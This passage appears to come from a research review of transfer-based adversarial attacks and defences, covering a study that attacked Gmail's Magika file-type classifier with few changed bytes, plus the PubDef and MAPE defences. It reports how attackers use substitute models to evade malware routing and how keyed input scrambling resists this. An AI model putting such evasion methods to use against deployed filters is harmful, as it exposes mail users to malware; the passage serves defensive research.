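Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, studied Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file may go to a scanner that cannot recognise the threat. They limited the attacker by the number of bytes changed, and used 1,130 files of 113 types in the evaluation.

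With ten bytes changed, a direct attack on the target succeeded about 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also trained one model of the same design from a different random start and computed the attack on that model instead. This attack succeeded against the target 35% of the time. As they trained more models and attacked them together, the success rate approached that of the direct attack.

The defender can make the private model less like anything the attacker trains, but simple changes were not enough. In one test, the defender secretly changed which parts of a file the network reads. This greatly weakened an attack built on a single model, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 variants succeeded more than 90% of the time.

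Nasr and colleagues also tried a defence similar to PubDef. They trained a private network on clean files and on adversarial files computed against the public Magika model. This helped against small changes, but attacks almost always succeeded when they changed more bytes than had been changed in the adversarial training files. Accuracy on clean files fell from 99% to 97% when those training files had ten changed bytes, and to below 90% when they had 15. Nasr and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could train substitutes in the same way, and did not pursue the method.

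The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the input with a secret key before the network processes it. Against this defence, a highly resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The defence works partly because file types have very distinct byte patterns, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would carry over to harder tasks without a large loss of accuracy.

These results show that forbidding the attacker to train a model can reduce an attack's success rate from about 90% to 35% or less. They do not measure PubDef's own weakness, because the main experiments attacked a file classifier without adversarial training. For PubDef, the most dangerous private source would probably be another PubDef network, which an attacker could train from the published method and the same public models. The 24 sources in the test did not include such a network. *Shared Vulnerabilities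 in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that attacks transfer strongly between defences with similar robust behaviour and weakly between others. Sibling models also made attacks on the ensemble-trained networks of 2017 considerably more effective.

### Whether the restricted attacker is realistic

In *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models*, a November 2023 summary, Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker is weaker than the usual ones. They defend the choice by arguing that downloading a model and running a published attack takes little skill, so they expect this to become the most common kind of attack. Other defences can handle the rest, since secrecy stops white-box attacks and monitoring can detect repeated queries. They think the assumption fits authentication and malware detection particularly well, because the system may catch the attacker at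 the first failure.

*TransferBench*, a benchmark of attacks computed on several source models, gives this view some support. It reports that refining a transferred attack with queries improves it only slightly. An attacker who starts from public models may therefore do nearly as well with few queries, though this does not apply to pure query attacks such as Square.

At the time of the attack in the Gmail study, Gmail was running parameters that Google had published, so downloading a public model was enough for a white-box attack. This confirms that public models are a serious risk, but it also shows that a defender cannot take secrecy for granted. Nasr and colleagues built their training set of 20 million files from VirusTotal and GitHub, without using the defender's data. Training thousands of models is expensive, but an attacker can afford to train one, and even one gave a useful success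 rate.

The assumption that attackers can't train their own models is hardest to justify for tasks like ImageNet, where anyone can get the training images and many people have trained a ResNet-50. It is more plausible when the training data is private and hard to replace, but such tasks are also likely to have fewer public models, so there is less for PubDef to defend against. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker looking for a cheap attack, but not for one with money and a particular target.

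### MAPE and the missing comparison

A more recent defence uses transferred examples without changing the classifier's parameters. In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a second network to remove perturbations from an image before the classifier receives it. During training, this network cleans a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, and its loss measures how well the classifier then labels them.

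The adversarial images come from several pre-trained models. Ensemble Adversarial Training picks its sources with equal probability, whereas MAPE favours a source that differs from the previous one. MAPE gives each candidate a difference factor by comparing the distributions of the two models' output scores on the same data. It multiplies this by a second factor, called negative momentum, which depends on how the models have been used so far, and rescales the products to add up to 1. For example, if two candidates have difference factors of 0.25 and 0.75 and negative momentum factors of 0.8 and 0.2, the products are 0.20 and 0.15, and the probabilities are 57% and 43%.

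With a ResNet-34 classifier, MAPE reached average defence rates above 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and above 71.5% on Mini-ImageNet. These averages are not comparable with PubDef's worst-case figures. Average and worst-case results can differ widely, as they did for the winner of the 2017 competition, which also removed perturbations before classification.

PubDef's success does not show whether transferred examples work better when they come from an iterative attack. PubDef differs from Ensemble Adversarial Training in its attack, source models, lack of self-generated examples and probably its budget. None of its ablations replaces PGD with a single-step attack. The malware study also used only a multi-step attack to make its training examples. MAPE's basic training procedure works with any attack, whether single-step or iterative.

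The closest earlier evidence comes from Na and colleagues' cascade training, which changed both the source and the attack, so it does not isolate the effect of the attack either. A direct test would train two copies of PubDef's network on the same sources, one with FGSM examples and one with PGD examples, and run the same 264 attacks on both. Since most of the default 260 gradient passes go into computing PGD examples, the single-step version would need only about 116. If it were nearly as robust, the original idea of training on transferred single-step examples would still be useful against this attacker.
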